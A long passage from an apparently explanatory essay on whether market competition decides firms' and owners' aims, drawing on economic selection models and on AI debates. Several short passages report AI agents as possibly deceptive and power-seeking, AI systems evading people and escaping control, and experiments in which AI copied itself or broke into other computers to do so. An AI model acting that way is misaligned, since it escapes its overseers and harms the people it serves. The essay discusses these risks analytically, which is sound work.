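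Hendrycks then made two predictions. The first is that companies and governments will let AI systems make more and more of their decisions, because those that hold back will lose to their competitors. A company that has an employee approve every order will be slower and more expensive than a rival that lets software place orders by itself. The second is that the most effective AI agents will spread, and that these will tend to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". He called such agents selfish, meaning that they advance their own survival and influence at other people's expense. Hendrycks thought people could still influence the outcome, and he recommended designing the agents' motivations carefully, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

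In 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, made a more sweeping argument in their essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written*. They argued that people discover technologies more than they design them, so humanity will develop roughly the same ones in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. Their evidence includes inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. According to Drago's *Technocalvinism*, they also argued that AI companies only seem to have a choice between building agents that do entire jobs and building tools that help workers do them, because systems that replace workers completely will be more competitive and so somebody will build them.

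Simultaneous inventions show that a technology was within reach, but they don't show that everyone had to use it in the same way or at the same speed. Drago, a co-founder of another start-up, argues that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others. If tools that assist workers arrive five years before systems that replace them, much may happen in that time even if full automation follows. *Human Agency at Stake* describes a related reply by Ilija Lichkovski, who accepts that history is constrained but thinks technological paths tend to diverge. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, is more sympathetic and accepts that how a society produces things largely shapes it. But he points out that the essay argues at length that technology determines social outcomes and offers almost no argument that the automated world will be a good one.

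The writer Jan Kulveit objects to a different step, arguing that the essay treats humanity's weak ability to coordinate as permanent when it could grow. If all the countries able to build a technology agreed to wait and could check on one another, none of them would fall behind by waiting. The incentives that the essay treats as fixed would then have changed. Such an agreement would work like Roe's industry-wide tax on a larger scale, and it has the same weakness, since one important country that stays out can restore the pressure on the rest.

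### Blind evolution or breeding

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich dispute Hendrycks's second prediction in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and over many generations this produced dogs that are mostly gentle toward people. Natural selection tends to make creatures selfish when no one controls which of them reproduce, but when people do control this, the result depends on what they want.

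Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems have so far been domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could choose the most lethal ones, much as some breeders chose the fiercest dogs. But a company whose customers want obedient software has reason to get rid of any system that pursues its own goals.

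They also think that products in a market evolve less like animals than Hendrycks suggests. Animals inherit their traits mostly from their parents, while companies copy features from competitors and sometimes redesign a product from scratch. This makes selfishness less likely to grow gradually over many generations, but it makes firms more likely to become alike, because a feature that sells well can spread through an industry without any firm closing.

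Competition could still push breeders toward dangerous products that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines competed fiercely while flying became much safer, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. They make a similar case for nuclear power, but concede that AI can go wrong in more ways because it has many more uses than a reactor, and that its builders understand its inner workings less well.

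The aviation example shows that competition doesn't always make products dangerous, but not that airlines had much choice. An airline that offered cheap, risky flights would soon have lost its passengers or its license. Customers and regulators can limit which strategies are workable as much as ruthless rivals can. Buyers of AI systems who want reliable obedience may leave developers as few options as buyers who want speed above all else.

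In April 2026, evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels reopened the question in *Evolvable AI*. The paper distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people choose which systems to copy, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which systems copy themselves and nobody sets the standard for success. Tierra, a program in which small pieces of code reproduced and competed for memory and processing time, is an early example of the ecosystem scenario. It produced parasites that nobody had designed.

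The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives reasons to doubt that breeding AI will stay as safe as breeding cattle. It argues that farmers have chosen traits such as milk yield, which don't affect their ability to control the animal, but AI developers choose for intelligence, which may help a system deceive people and escape. Any imperfect attempt to stop systems from reproducing would also favor the ones best at getting around it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

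Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that developers have spent decades making chess programs stronger without making them harder to control. The three scientists had also objected that nobody controls the breeding alone, since users, hobbyists and competitors all copy and modify AI models, and some want systems that hold people's attention or get past filters. Boudry considers this breeding by many people, which is how most crops and dogs developed. A company that designs software to be addictive does harm, as tobacco companies have, but the harm comes from its pursuit of profit, not from blind evolution.

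That answer classifies the process, but calling managers breeders doesn't establish how free they are to choose. A tobacco company that made its cigarettes less addictive might have lost customers to one that didn't. Whether it could afford to make that change depends on its economic rents, its rivals and the law.

Breeders can also get traits they did not choose. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behavior, and that behavioral tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts the risk in *What Does AI Want?* but notes that dog breeders also worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) found that charging AI agents in a small simulated market for the length of their output also made them less accurate,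 though no one had rewarded inaccuracy.

The two sides agree that AI systems reproducing beyond human control would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing them. They disagree about how close such systems are. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or broke into other computers to do so. These experiments show that the systems can reproduce, but long-term evolution would also require the copies to vary, compete and pass on their differences. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to tell when a system has moved from one scenario toward the other.

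### Technologies, strategies and aims

These arguments support different claims, though they often appear together as proof that competition leaves people nothing to decide. Restaurants on a busy street may all have to accept payment cards, yet serve quite different food. Two restaurants with the same menu and prices may also have different aims, such as supporting a family or funding a shelter.

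| Source | Must rivals adopt the same technology? | Must they follow the same strategy? | Must they have the same aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | If it is the most profitable | Only if they face the same options | No |
| Roe | Not discussed | No, but strong competition rules out costly purposes | No, but the aim has to pay for itself |
| Dafoe | Largely, over long periods | Partly, since institutions spread too | No |
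| Hendrycks | Yes, for AI that makes decisions | Partly, in giving up control to AI | Selection favors selfish aims among AI agents |
| Mechanize's founders | Yes, including full automation | Not beyond automating | No |
| Boudry and Friederich | Not disputed | No | No, as long as people control which AI systems spread |
| Müller and colleagues | They expect developers to use evolution | Not discussed | Selfish aims are likely if control fails |

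The case for shared technology is the strongest of the three, because a cheaper or more powerful method can help organizations that want very different things. For competition to leave only one strategy, the same method would also have to remain the most profitable for every firm after its rivals adopt it, which was not true of the bakeries and cafés.

None of these authors shows that a firm's owners must all want the same thing. Friedman's argument works whatever managers want, as long as their behavior fits profit maximization. Hendrycks comes closest, but he predicts that the AI agents will be selfish, not their owners. A company's owners could use such agents to earn money for a hospital if they still controlled the agents and could decide where the money went.

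## The view that competition governs means and leaves final ends free

Suppose the owner of one firm wants to pay for a hospital and the owner of its rival wants a fleet of yachts. Both need customers, cheap supplies and reliable staff, so they may charge the same prices, buy the same machines and hire from the same agencies. If they do, an accountant who saw only the firms' books could not tell which owner wanted the hospital until the owners spent their profits. People who think that competition governs means but not final ends expect most rivalry to be like this, and they accept much of Friedman's argument about methods.

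### A race between two civilizations

The purest version of the argument is about civilizations rather than firms. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future, imagined two civilizations that set out at about the same time to colonize an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who live rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as they can. The Locusts devote no resources to anyone's happiness, but the paper suggests that this gives them only a small advantage in expanding.

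Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost as well as the Locusts, because they could behave like Locusts until they arrived at the most distant galaxies within reach, and only then start making people happy. Both civilizations would send out probes that land, mine the local rock and build copies of themselves. Each probe would already carry an enormous amount of software and data, and instructions about what to do after the race might add one part in a billion to it. Data makes up a small part of the probe's mass, so Shulman thought the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts, which is less than the difference that meteorites and uneven gaps between stars would make.

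His conclusion depends on the race for stars ending. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach, so the handicap has only a limited time to matter. If there were always more unclaimed stars in every direction, even this tiny handicap would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything beyond them. His conclusion also depends on the Eudaimonians keeping their aim as they spread. Animals mutate from one generation to the next, but computers can preserve an aim by comparing copies of their instructions and correcting the errors.

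Readers of the post raised two doubts that also apply to firms. One wrote that holding back for so long takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Another asked whether the colonists could keep what they had reached, since a colony that had to use everything for defense would have nothing left for happiness. Shulman replied that the distances between stars are very large, and that a threatened colony could at least use up its resources quickly on what it valued.

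A firm is worse placed than a probe in all these respects. Its race has no fixed end, its employees come and go, and its rivals may be across the street. A supermarket chain that has won most of a city's trade usually has to keep its prices low to hold on to it, so its owners may never be able to turn safely to their real purpose.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the idea in more general terms in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory. In symmetrical games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

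Christiano considered AI systems whose goals differ from those of the people around them. He assumed that for any strategy such a system could use to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. Their influence would be flexible, meaning that they could decide later how to use it. If people held 99% of the world's resources and the AI system held 1%, they could divide into 99 groups, each copy the system's strategy, and expect to end up with about 99% of the influence.

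An owner who hasn't yet decided what to do with her profits can copy the price cuts of a rival who decided long ago. The rival gains no advantage from having decided, because money is useful for almost any aim.

Christiano called this an assumption because he could think of many ways in which it might fail. Among them were these:

- People may not learn how to make AI systems pursue human goals, in which case they cannot safely copy a rival that relies on such systems.
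- People's values may drift over the generations, so that those who finally use the influence want something different from those who set out to gain it.
- People are physically fragile. An AI system that needs no air or food can threaten them in ways they cannot match.
- Persuasion may turn out to be an important weapon, and an AI system may be better at changing people's minds than they are at changing its goals.
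- Some people care less about the distant future than their competitors do, and so will put less effort into influencing it.

Christiano thought the last of these might give AI systems a one-time advantage without changing the basic picture. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who discussed the post with him, answered that even a one-time advantage could cause people to lose much of the future's potential value. He also doubted that people could copy a strategy too complicated for them to understand. Christiano replied that they would not have to understand every step, because they could ask their own AI systems to make money for them and keep them in control of it, and leave the methods to the systems.

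That reply makes the third view depend on control. An owner who doesn't understand how her firm makes money can still choose what the money is for, as long as the money reaches her and she can tell if it stops.

### Competing without being changed by it

The owner must also still want the same thing when the competition ends, or at least have changed her mind for reasons she accepts. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), Christiano distinguished two activities that tend to interfere with each other. Deliberation involves people working out what they want, learning about the world and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars.

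Christiano imagined two rivals, Alice and Bob, who plan to compete now and think about their aims later. After many years of competing they will be different people, with habits and opinions suited to the contest. They could agree to stop competing while they think, but this would be hard because each would have to give up any investment that might put them ahead. Christiano hoped that AI systems would let them do both at once. If Alice and Bob each had a system that reliably acted for them, the systems could compete while their owners thought. If the systems were not reliable, the best way to compete might be to hand power to systems whose own goal was to compete, and Alice could end up competing against her own AI.

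Wealthy families already try something similar when they hire managers to run the business and set up a foundation to decide how to give the profits away. Christiano pointed out several ways the two activities would still affect each other. Alice and Bob learn by talking, but each can also use the conversation to manipulate the other. Before either knows who will win, they might agree to treat each other well, but they lose that chance if the contest moves faster than their discussion.

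Christiano was also reluctant to give up one benefit of competition, which is that people who reason badly tend to lose money to people who reason well. If an owner's wealth no longer depended on how she reasoned, she could spend a fortune on a project that nobody, including her, would like on reflection. He still favored separating the two activities, but said he had no settled view on how to keep some of this discipline.

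### Aims that have to be paid for along the way

Shulman's Eudaimonians have an aim they can postpone for billions of years, but many human aims can't be postponed that long. The table shows three owners who each start with capital of 100 and earn 10% a year on it. They spend different amounts on their aims and reinvest the rest.

| Spent on the aim each year | Total spent after 30 years | Capital after 30 years |
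|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,745 |
| 1% of capital | 136 | 1,327 |
| 3% of capital | 283 | 761 |

The first owner can now spend far more on her aim than the other two have spent or have left. If all three firms serve the same market, she can also build more factories and survive a longer price war. The third owner still makes money, but his firm pays investors 7%, and those who don't share his aim may prefer a firm that pays 8%.

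Whether the first owner did better depends on what she wanted. She can build a much larger museum if that was her aim, but if she wanted to help the sick, some of the people she could have helped in the first year have died. Waiting completely defeats aims that concern how the firm makes its money. A vegetarian who runs a steakhouse for thirty years to pay for a meat-free restaurant spends those years selling meat.

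Competition over means therefore favors some ends over others. It puts the museum builder ahead of the doctor, and it may put an owner with no particular aim ahead of both.

### How markets select for patience

Economists have worked out how strong this pressure is under certain conditions. In their models, each investor has a discount factor, β, a measure of patience. An investor with a β of 0.96 values a dollar's worth of consumption next year as much as 96 cents' worth today. Consumption is whatever she takes out of her investments and uses up. Buying a yacht and giving to a hospital both count, so a generous owner can look just like an impatient one.

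Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, assumed that markets are complete, so that people can trade every risk, and that the economy's total resources never grow past a fixed limit. Under these conditions each investor i has a survival index:

s(i) = ln β(i) − Σ p(s) × ln [p(s) / p(i,s)]

Here p(s) is the true probability of state s, such as a wet year, and p(i,s) is the probability that investor i gives it. The first term rises with patience. The second term, relative entropy, is subtracted from the first. It is zero if the investor's beliefs are correct and grows as those beliefs get further from the truth. Anyone whose index is lower than somebody else's eventually vanishes, meaning their consumption shrinks toward zero. The index does not include attitudes to risk.

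Investors lose money when they misjudge the odds because they bet most heavily on outcomes they think likely and gladly sell claims on outcomes they think almost impossible. Those who judge the odds correctly collect more often. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among equally patient investors, the most accurate forecasters prosper most. When investors also differ in patience, greater patience can make up for less accurate forecasts, and vice versa.

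Suppose Clara and David each own investments worth 100. Both have correct beliefs and logarithmic utility, so each doubling of their consumption adds the same amount to their satisfaction. Clara's discount factor is 0.96 and David's is 0.95. Blume and Easley showed that such an investor, with discount factor β, consumes the fraction 1 − β of her wealth each year and invests the rest. In the first year Clara consumes 4 and invests 96, while David consumes 5 and invests 95. Because they agree about the odds, they choose the same mix of investments and earn the same rate of return, so the return does not affect the ratio of David's wealth to Clara's. That ratio is multiplied each year by 0.95/0.96, or about 0.99.

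| Years | David's wealth as a fraction of Clara's | David's share of their combined wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 66 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.35 | 26% |
| 200 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

David never goes bankrupt. If he and Clara together consume 9 every year, his share falls from 5 in the first year to about 2.7 after a century. The pressure on him is real, but he would hardly notice it in his lifetime, and in the early years he has more money to spend than Clara.

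Now add Elena, whose discount factor is 0.99 but who thinks that 60% of years will be wet when the true figure is 50%.

| | Patience, ln β | Error | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | −0.041 | 0 | −0.041 |
| David | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| Elena | −0.010 | 0.020 | −0.030 |

Elena's mistake costs her about 2% of her wealth a year compared with someone who knows the odds, but she saves enough to make up for it. Her wealth relative to Clara's doubles about every 67 years on average, faster in wet years and more slowly in dry ones. Eventually she owns nearly everything, and market prices then imply a 60% chance of rain. Blume and Easley noted that market selection does not always favor the best forecasters when investors differ in patience.

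Selection among owners can also change the return that firms have to earn. With no growth and no risk, investors like David keep holding capital only if it returns at least 1/0.95 − 1, or 5.3% a year, while Clara accepts 4.2%. As she comes to own more of the economy, the required return falls toward her figure, and slow projects that David would never have funded become viable. Competition between investors may therefore leave managers with more choice. There is some evidence of a similar effect in the United States. Mian, Straub and Sufi, in *What explains the decline in r\*?*, found that from 1950 to 2019 high-income households saved a markedly larger share of their income than other households born in the same years. They argue that growing inequality, by shifting income to these households, lowered interest rates more than the aging of the baby boomers did.

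### Why the pressure may be weaker in practice

The result is a theorem whose conditions seldom all hold. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, list incomplete markets and rapid growth in consumption among the reasons it can fail. In one of their examples, some investors are too optimistic about a stock and bid up its price. Other investors correctly decide that saving isn't worthwhile at that price, so they consume more, invest less, and over time lose their share of the market to the optimists.

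The number of investors also matters. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, studied a market with so many small investors that each one is negligible. In his model, lucky investors with mistaken beliefs can do better than skillful ones, and attitudes to risk affect who survives. Prices can become accurate even when the accurate investors do not survive.

Owners also die, and their heirs may not take after them. Over 33 years, David's extra spending reduces his wealth relative to Clara's by about 29%. If each new generation is as likely to be patient as impatient, whatever its parents were like, some families will still become richer than others by luck, but patience will give no family a lasting advantage. Parents can pass on a fortune more easily than self-restraint, so Winter's objection to Friedman applies here too.

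Taxes can stop the process before one owner has everything. Suppose the government takes 1% of Clara's and David's wealth each year and divides the proceeds equally between them. If this doesn't change how much either of them saves, Clara's share rises to about 71% and stays there.

### Saving after AI replaces labor

Some of these limits might weaken if machines could do all the work. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that patient owners' wealth would then grow faster than everyone else's.

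In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more than poor people and earn better returns. Many economists replied that capital needs workers. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate capital, each extra unit earns less and wages rise. This has kept capital's share of income in developed countries between about 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel think the critics were right about the past, but that their argument will fail once robots can do the workers' jobs. More capital would then no longer raise wages or much reduce the return on capital.

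If everyone then saved the same share of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had no sudden losses, inequality would settle at some high level. But Trammell and Patel do not expect people to save at the same rate. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and live entirely on their investments, and one saves 90% of its income while the other saves 80%. After fifty years, the second family has 79% as much wealth as the first if the return is 5% a year, but only 43% if the return is 20%.

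The higher return makes the gap between these two families grow faster because both save a fixed share of their income. Clara and David instead spend a fixed share of their wealth, so the gap between them grows at the same speed whatever return they earn. Whether AI would speed up selection for patience therefore depends partly on the way rich families decide how much to spend, including whether they use a higher return to live better or reinvest it.

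Wages also allow a spendthrift heir to get a job and start saving again, and some large fortunes have begun that way. If work no longer paid, Trammell and Patel argue, a family that had spent its capital would never recover. They expect this prospect to make rich people more willing to restrict their heirs' spending with trusts that release money slowly. In their view, most of the world's wealth would eventually belong to those who started out richest, saved most, took roughly the amount of risk that makes wealth grow fastest, and bound themselves and their heirs to keep saving and investing this way.

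American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which limits their growth at current returns. If investments returned several times that, a foundation could meet the requirement and still grow very quickly. A charitable cause whose supporters were willing to wait would then end up with far more money than one whose supporters wanted to help at once.

Governments could prevent this. Trammell and Patel mainly propose a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners cannot avoid it by investing elsewhere. They also consider requiring everyone to spend a minimum share of their wealth, which would directly limit how much patient people can save. If Clara had to spend 5% a year, as David does, she would stop gaining on him.

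In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects that the essay goes straight to an extreme case. He argues that labor's share of income can fall to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital keeps growing faster than labor forever. The second would require the return on new capital to stay above what savers demand plus depreciation, no matter how much capital already existed. Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share could rise to 60% or 70% and stop there. Workers would then still matter, and a tax on capital would hurt them by leaving them fewer machines to work with.

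Rapid progress could itself slow capital accumulation by making existing machines obsolete. If savers want a 4% annual return, a machine that loses 10% of its value each year has to earn 14% to be worth buying. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose about 30% of their value a year, so the chips would have to earn 34%.

Albrecht's objection is more about how much income goes to capital than about who ends up owning the capital. If some savers are satisfied with a 3% return and others want 5%, the patient ones will keep buying machines after the others have stopped, even in an economy where most people still work. But wages would let the others rebuild their savings, so the patient would gain on them more slowly. Much therefore depends on how close machines come to reproducing themselves without human help. Trammell discussed ways to measure this in a 2026 interview with Forethought,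 a research organization. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that people on both sides of such debates often don't state their most important assumptions.

One of those assumptions is that the owners will still be human. A coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay about people losing influence to AI, commented under Trammell and Patel's essay that AI systems would be more likely to end up owning the capital. Fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, and AI systems would know better than people which kinds to buy. Clara's patience would help her little if she kept saving in assets that were losing value.

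The same commenter objected that economists treat what people want as fixed, even though culture shapes it. If AI systems came to produce most of that culture, a family could keep legal control of its fortune but gradually come to want whatever the systems encouraged. A trust that nobody can alter would protect the founder's aim from this, but it would also prevent the heirs from correcting the founder's mistakes. Correcting such mistakes is part of the deliberation that Christiano hoped to protect from competition.

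## Whether the firms that survive are profit maximizers

Friedman expected market selection to leave mostly firms that behave as if they maximized profit. Later economists modeled his argument mathematically, and several reached a different answer. In one model, profit maximizers are certain to fail, while other firms may last forever. In another, a firm outlives its rival by choosing to earn less. The results depend a good deal on what counts as profit and as winning.

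### A payout policy that always ends in failure

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) modeled a firm whose earnings vary at random. Earnings, which can be negative, go into the firm's capital stock, and the manager can pay the owners from it. If the stock reaches zero, the firm fails permanently.

Suppose earnings average m a year with variance s, the firm starts with capital y, and it pays out a steady amount w each year. If w is less than m, its chance of never failing is

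1 − exp[−2(m − w)y/s]

With average earnings of 10 a year, payouts of 8, a variance of 100 and capital of 50, the firm's chance of surviving forever is 1 − exp(−2), or about 86%. If it paid out 9 a year, the chance would be 63%, and if it paid out 10, zero. The firm that steadily pays out 8 can last forever because it keeps 2 a year on average, so its reserve tends to outgrow any run of losses. It is most likely to fail early, while the reserve is small.

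To compare this firm with a profit maximizer, Dutta and Radner defined profit as the money that reaches the owners. Their profit maximizer chooses the policy with the highest expected discounted payouts. They didn't use earnings because the best policy would then be never to pay anything out, which would keep the firm earning for as long as possible, but the owners would receive nothing.

For this manager, a dollar left in the firm guards against failure but delays a payment. The first few dollars of reserve are valuable, and each further dollar adds less protection. At some level, b\*, an extra dollar in the firm is worth exactly a dollar in the owners' pockets. The maximizer pays out nothing while the reserve is below b\* and everything above it. When the manager can't change the average or the variance of earnings, the level is

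b\* = 2 ln(λ/θ)/(λ + θ)

where r is the discount rate, θ is the positive root of ½sx² + mx − r = 0, and λ is the negative root without its minus sign. In the example, with a discount rate of 8%, b\* is about 30.6. A maximizer that started with 50 would pay out 19.4 immediately.

Its reserve can never exceed 30.6 after that. Each time the reserve reaches this level, there is a small chance that a run of losses will wipe it out before it recovers. The firm faces this risk repeatedly, so it is certain to fail eventually. The table compares the two policies, using Dutta and Radner's formulas for b\* and the firm's average life.

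| | Variance of 100 | Variance of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer's highest reserve, b\* | 30.6 | 65.4 |
| Maximizer's chance of never failing | 0 | 0 |
| Maximizer's average life | 223 years | 43 years |
| Steady payer's chance of never failing | 86% | 39% |
| Present value of the maximizer's payouts | 144 | 109 |
| Present value of the steady payer's payouts | 96 | 72 |

The maximizer's failure may be far off, and its owners do better in the meantime. They accept the risk of failure because, at an annual discount rate of 8%, a million dollars due in 223 years is worth a few cents today. When earnings are more variable, the maximizer keeps a larger reserve but still fails much sooner.

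If new firms keep opening, the maximizers gradually become a small minority. Suppose one maximizer and one steady payer open each year, each with capital of 50 and a variance of 400. Maximizers last 43 years on average, so the number in business levels off at about 43. About 39% of steady payers never fail, so the number of these permanent survivors grows by about 0.39 a year. They outnumber the maximizers after roughly 110 years and keep increasing.

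In the simplest version of the model, the two firms sell the same things in the same way and differ only in how much cash they pay out. Managers who can also choose their risks take bigger ones as the reserve grows. Close to failure, a maximizer picks the highest average earnings relative to variance, exactly as a manager who cared only about survival would. With a full reserve, it picks the highest average regardless of variance. The result therefore shows that a surviving firm need not maximize its payouts, but it offers little evidence on whether rivals can sell different products or serve different customers.

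### Investors who could get more elsewhere

The steady payer can survive only if somebody funds it first. Suppose it needs 30 for unrecoverable setup costs as well as the 50 in cash. For each dollar invested, the steady payer's payouts are worth $1.20 today and the maximizer's $1.80. Investors will fund either firm if they can get $1.10 elsewhere, but only the maximizer if they can get $1.50.

A firm that doesn't maximize profit can therefore get funding only if the required return is below the best return it could achieve. If the two returns are equal, every funded firm has to maximize profit, and in this model every funded firm eventually fails.

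Dutta and Radner thought the required return would usually be lower, because some firms are more productive than others. If investors have more money than the best firms can use, they also fund weaker ones, and the weakest firm they fund sets the return that every firm must offer. That firm has to maximize profit to offer it, but more productive firms can offer the same return without maximizing profit.

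A manager can use this surplus to keep the firm alive. Suppose investors require $1.50 and the best achievable return is $1.80. The manager runs the firm exactly as a maximizer would, but pays investors five-sixths of what a maximizer would withdraw, which gives them the $1.50 they require. He leaves the remaining sixth in the firm, though he could have taken it for himself. If the firm later has bad luck that would have caused a maximizer to fail, it may still have a reserve, and it can then switch to small, steady payouts.

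Competitors might copy the most productive firms and remove the surplus. Dutta and Radner replied that as long as copying takes any time, firms differ in the meantime and some that don't maximize will find funding. Only instant and unlimited copying would force every funded firm to maximize. This is correct, but faster copying also narrows the differences between firms. If the best firm could return $1.80 and investors required $1.79, its manager could give up only one cent of that return and still get funding.

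### Rescues and takeovers

It is less clear why investors would let a good firm die. In the example with a variance of 100, a maximizer that has run out of cash still has expected earnings of 10 a year. Investing 30.6 would restore a business worth 125, so a rescue is worthwhile unless fees and other costs exceed about 94.

Dutta and Radner accepted that a firm will survive if rescues are cheap enough for its owners to keep paying for them. They answered that each rescue may cost more than the last, until scrapping the firm becomes the better choice, but this works only if the cost rises far enough. Their other answer is more convincing for young firms. Shareholders often can't tell bad luck from bad management, so they may sensibly agree to dismiss a manager once losses reach a certain amount. A profit-maximizing manager will then eventually lose the job, even if the business was sound.

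Their result applies best to firms that can't get outside money at all. *Precautionary Saving in a Financially-Constrained Firm* (Abel and Panageas, 2020) treats such a firm's cash as savings against bad times and derives a formula for how much the firm should aim to hold.

Takeovers threaten the steady payer instead. After a century of average luck, it would have about 250 in cash, but its payments of 8 a year would be worth at most 100 to its owners. A buyer could withdraw about 219 at once, leave 30.6 in the firm and still own a business worth 125. The buyer would gain up to 244 by ending the policy of steady payments that had kept the firm safe.

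Dutta and Radner left takeovers out of their model but discussed what would happen if they were possible. Buying a large block of shares and fighting for control is expensive, and the departing managers take knowledge with them. If the expense and the loss of knowledge are great enough, no takeover will be profitable. If they are moderate, the threat of a takeover will limit how much cash managers accumulate but won't stop them from accumulating it. A founder who owns most of the shares can also refuse to sell. Permanent survivors are therefore more likely among firms whose owners want them to last than among firms whose shares anyone can buy.

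There is some evidence that people hold more cash than would maximize profit. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (Oprea, 2014), participants controlled an account whose balance moved up or down several times a second, slightly more often up than down. They set a ceiling, and the computer paid them whatever rose above it. An account that reached zero stayed there for the rest of the round. Each round ended at a random moment, and participants lost any cash still in the account.

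When the most profitable ceiling also gave the account a good chance of surviving, participants moved quickly toward it. When profit and survival conflicted, they kept setting the ceiling too high, even with more practice. Risk aversion can't explain this, because Oprea showed in the paper's online supplement (2014) that the typical participant's ceiling made earnings both lower on average and more variable, since cash left in the account could still disappear. Someone who wanted only to avoid risk would have withdrawn everything at once and gone bankrupt on purpose. The participants seem to have confused the account's survival with their own earnings. If managers make the same mistake, many firms will hoard cash even though nobody has decided to put survival before profit.

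### Outlasting a rival by earning less

Dutta and Radner's firms compete for investors but not for customers. Firms that share a market can also affect one another's survival. Schaffer (1989) showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power, meaning its decisions affect the price, may outlast its competitors by giving up profit if this lowers their profits even more. He called such behavior spiteful.

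Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output. If each makes 40 units, neither can earn more by changing its own output. The table shows what happens if firm X makes 60 instead.

| Output of X | Output of Y | Price | Profit of X | Profit of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 1,800 | 900 |
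| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When firm X raises its output to 60 units, it loses 400 and firm Y loses 800. If each needs 1,000 a year to satisfy its investors, only X survives. Y's best reply is to cut its output to 30, which still earns it only 900. Once Y closes, X can sell the same 60 units at a price of 60 and earn 3,600.

Firm X does not maximize this year's profit, but it may maximize its discounted profit. It gives up 400 a year until Y closes and gains 2,000 a year afterward. At a discount rate of 8%, this is profitable as long as Y closes within about 23 years and no newcomer takes Y's place. If Y cuts its output to 30 right away, X gives up nothing. The example therefore casts more doubt on the survival of firms that maximize profit year by year than on the survival of firms that look further ahead.

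Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly*, studied what happens when both firms care only about beating each other. The difference between their profits is

(q₁ − q₂) × (price − cost)

where q₁ and q₂ are their outputs and cost is the cost of one unit. In this market, a firm that makes 60 units can never fall behind. If its rival makes fewer, the price stays above cost, and whichever firm sells more earns more. If its rival makes more, the price falls below cost, and whichever firm sells more loses more. But if both firms choose this output, neither earns anything.

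In one example, a company with two plants gives a bonus to whichever manager makes more profit. Both managers choose the output that guarantees they won't fall behind the other, and the company's profit disappears. Rival firms that judged success only by who was ahead could ruin themselves in the same way, because survival depends on what a firm earns, not on its rank.

Spite works less well between firms that sell different products. Suppose each unit a rival makes lowers a firm's price half as much as each unit the firm makes itself. By Amir and colleagues' formulas, each firm then earns 2,304 if both maximize their own profit and 1,800 if both play to win. If the products don't compete at all, each firm earns 3,600 either way. A firm with a distinctive product is therefore harder to drive out. Firms are also harder to drive out in a market with many small sellers, because no single seller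 can change the price much.

### Surviving and dominating

A firm survives if it stays in the market, and it dominates if it ends up with nearly all of the market's wealth or sales. Repeated bets illustrate the difference. Suppose a gambler stakes the same share of her wealth on every bet, with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. The table shows her wealth after 300 bets if she starts with $25 and wins exactly 60% of the bets.

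| Share of wealth staked | Average gain per bet | Typical growth per bet | Typical wealth after 300 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $2,279 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $10,504 |
| 39% | 7.8% | About 0 | About $24 |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% | Less than 1 cent |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin at the first loss | $0 |

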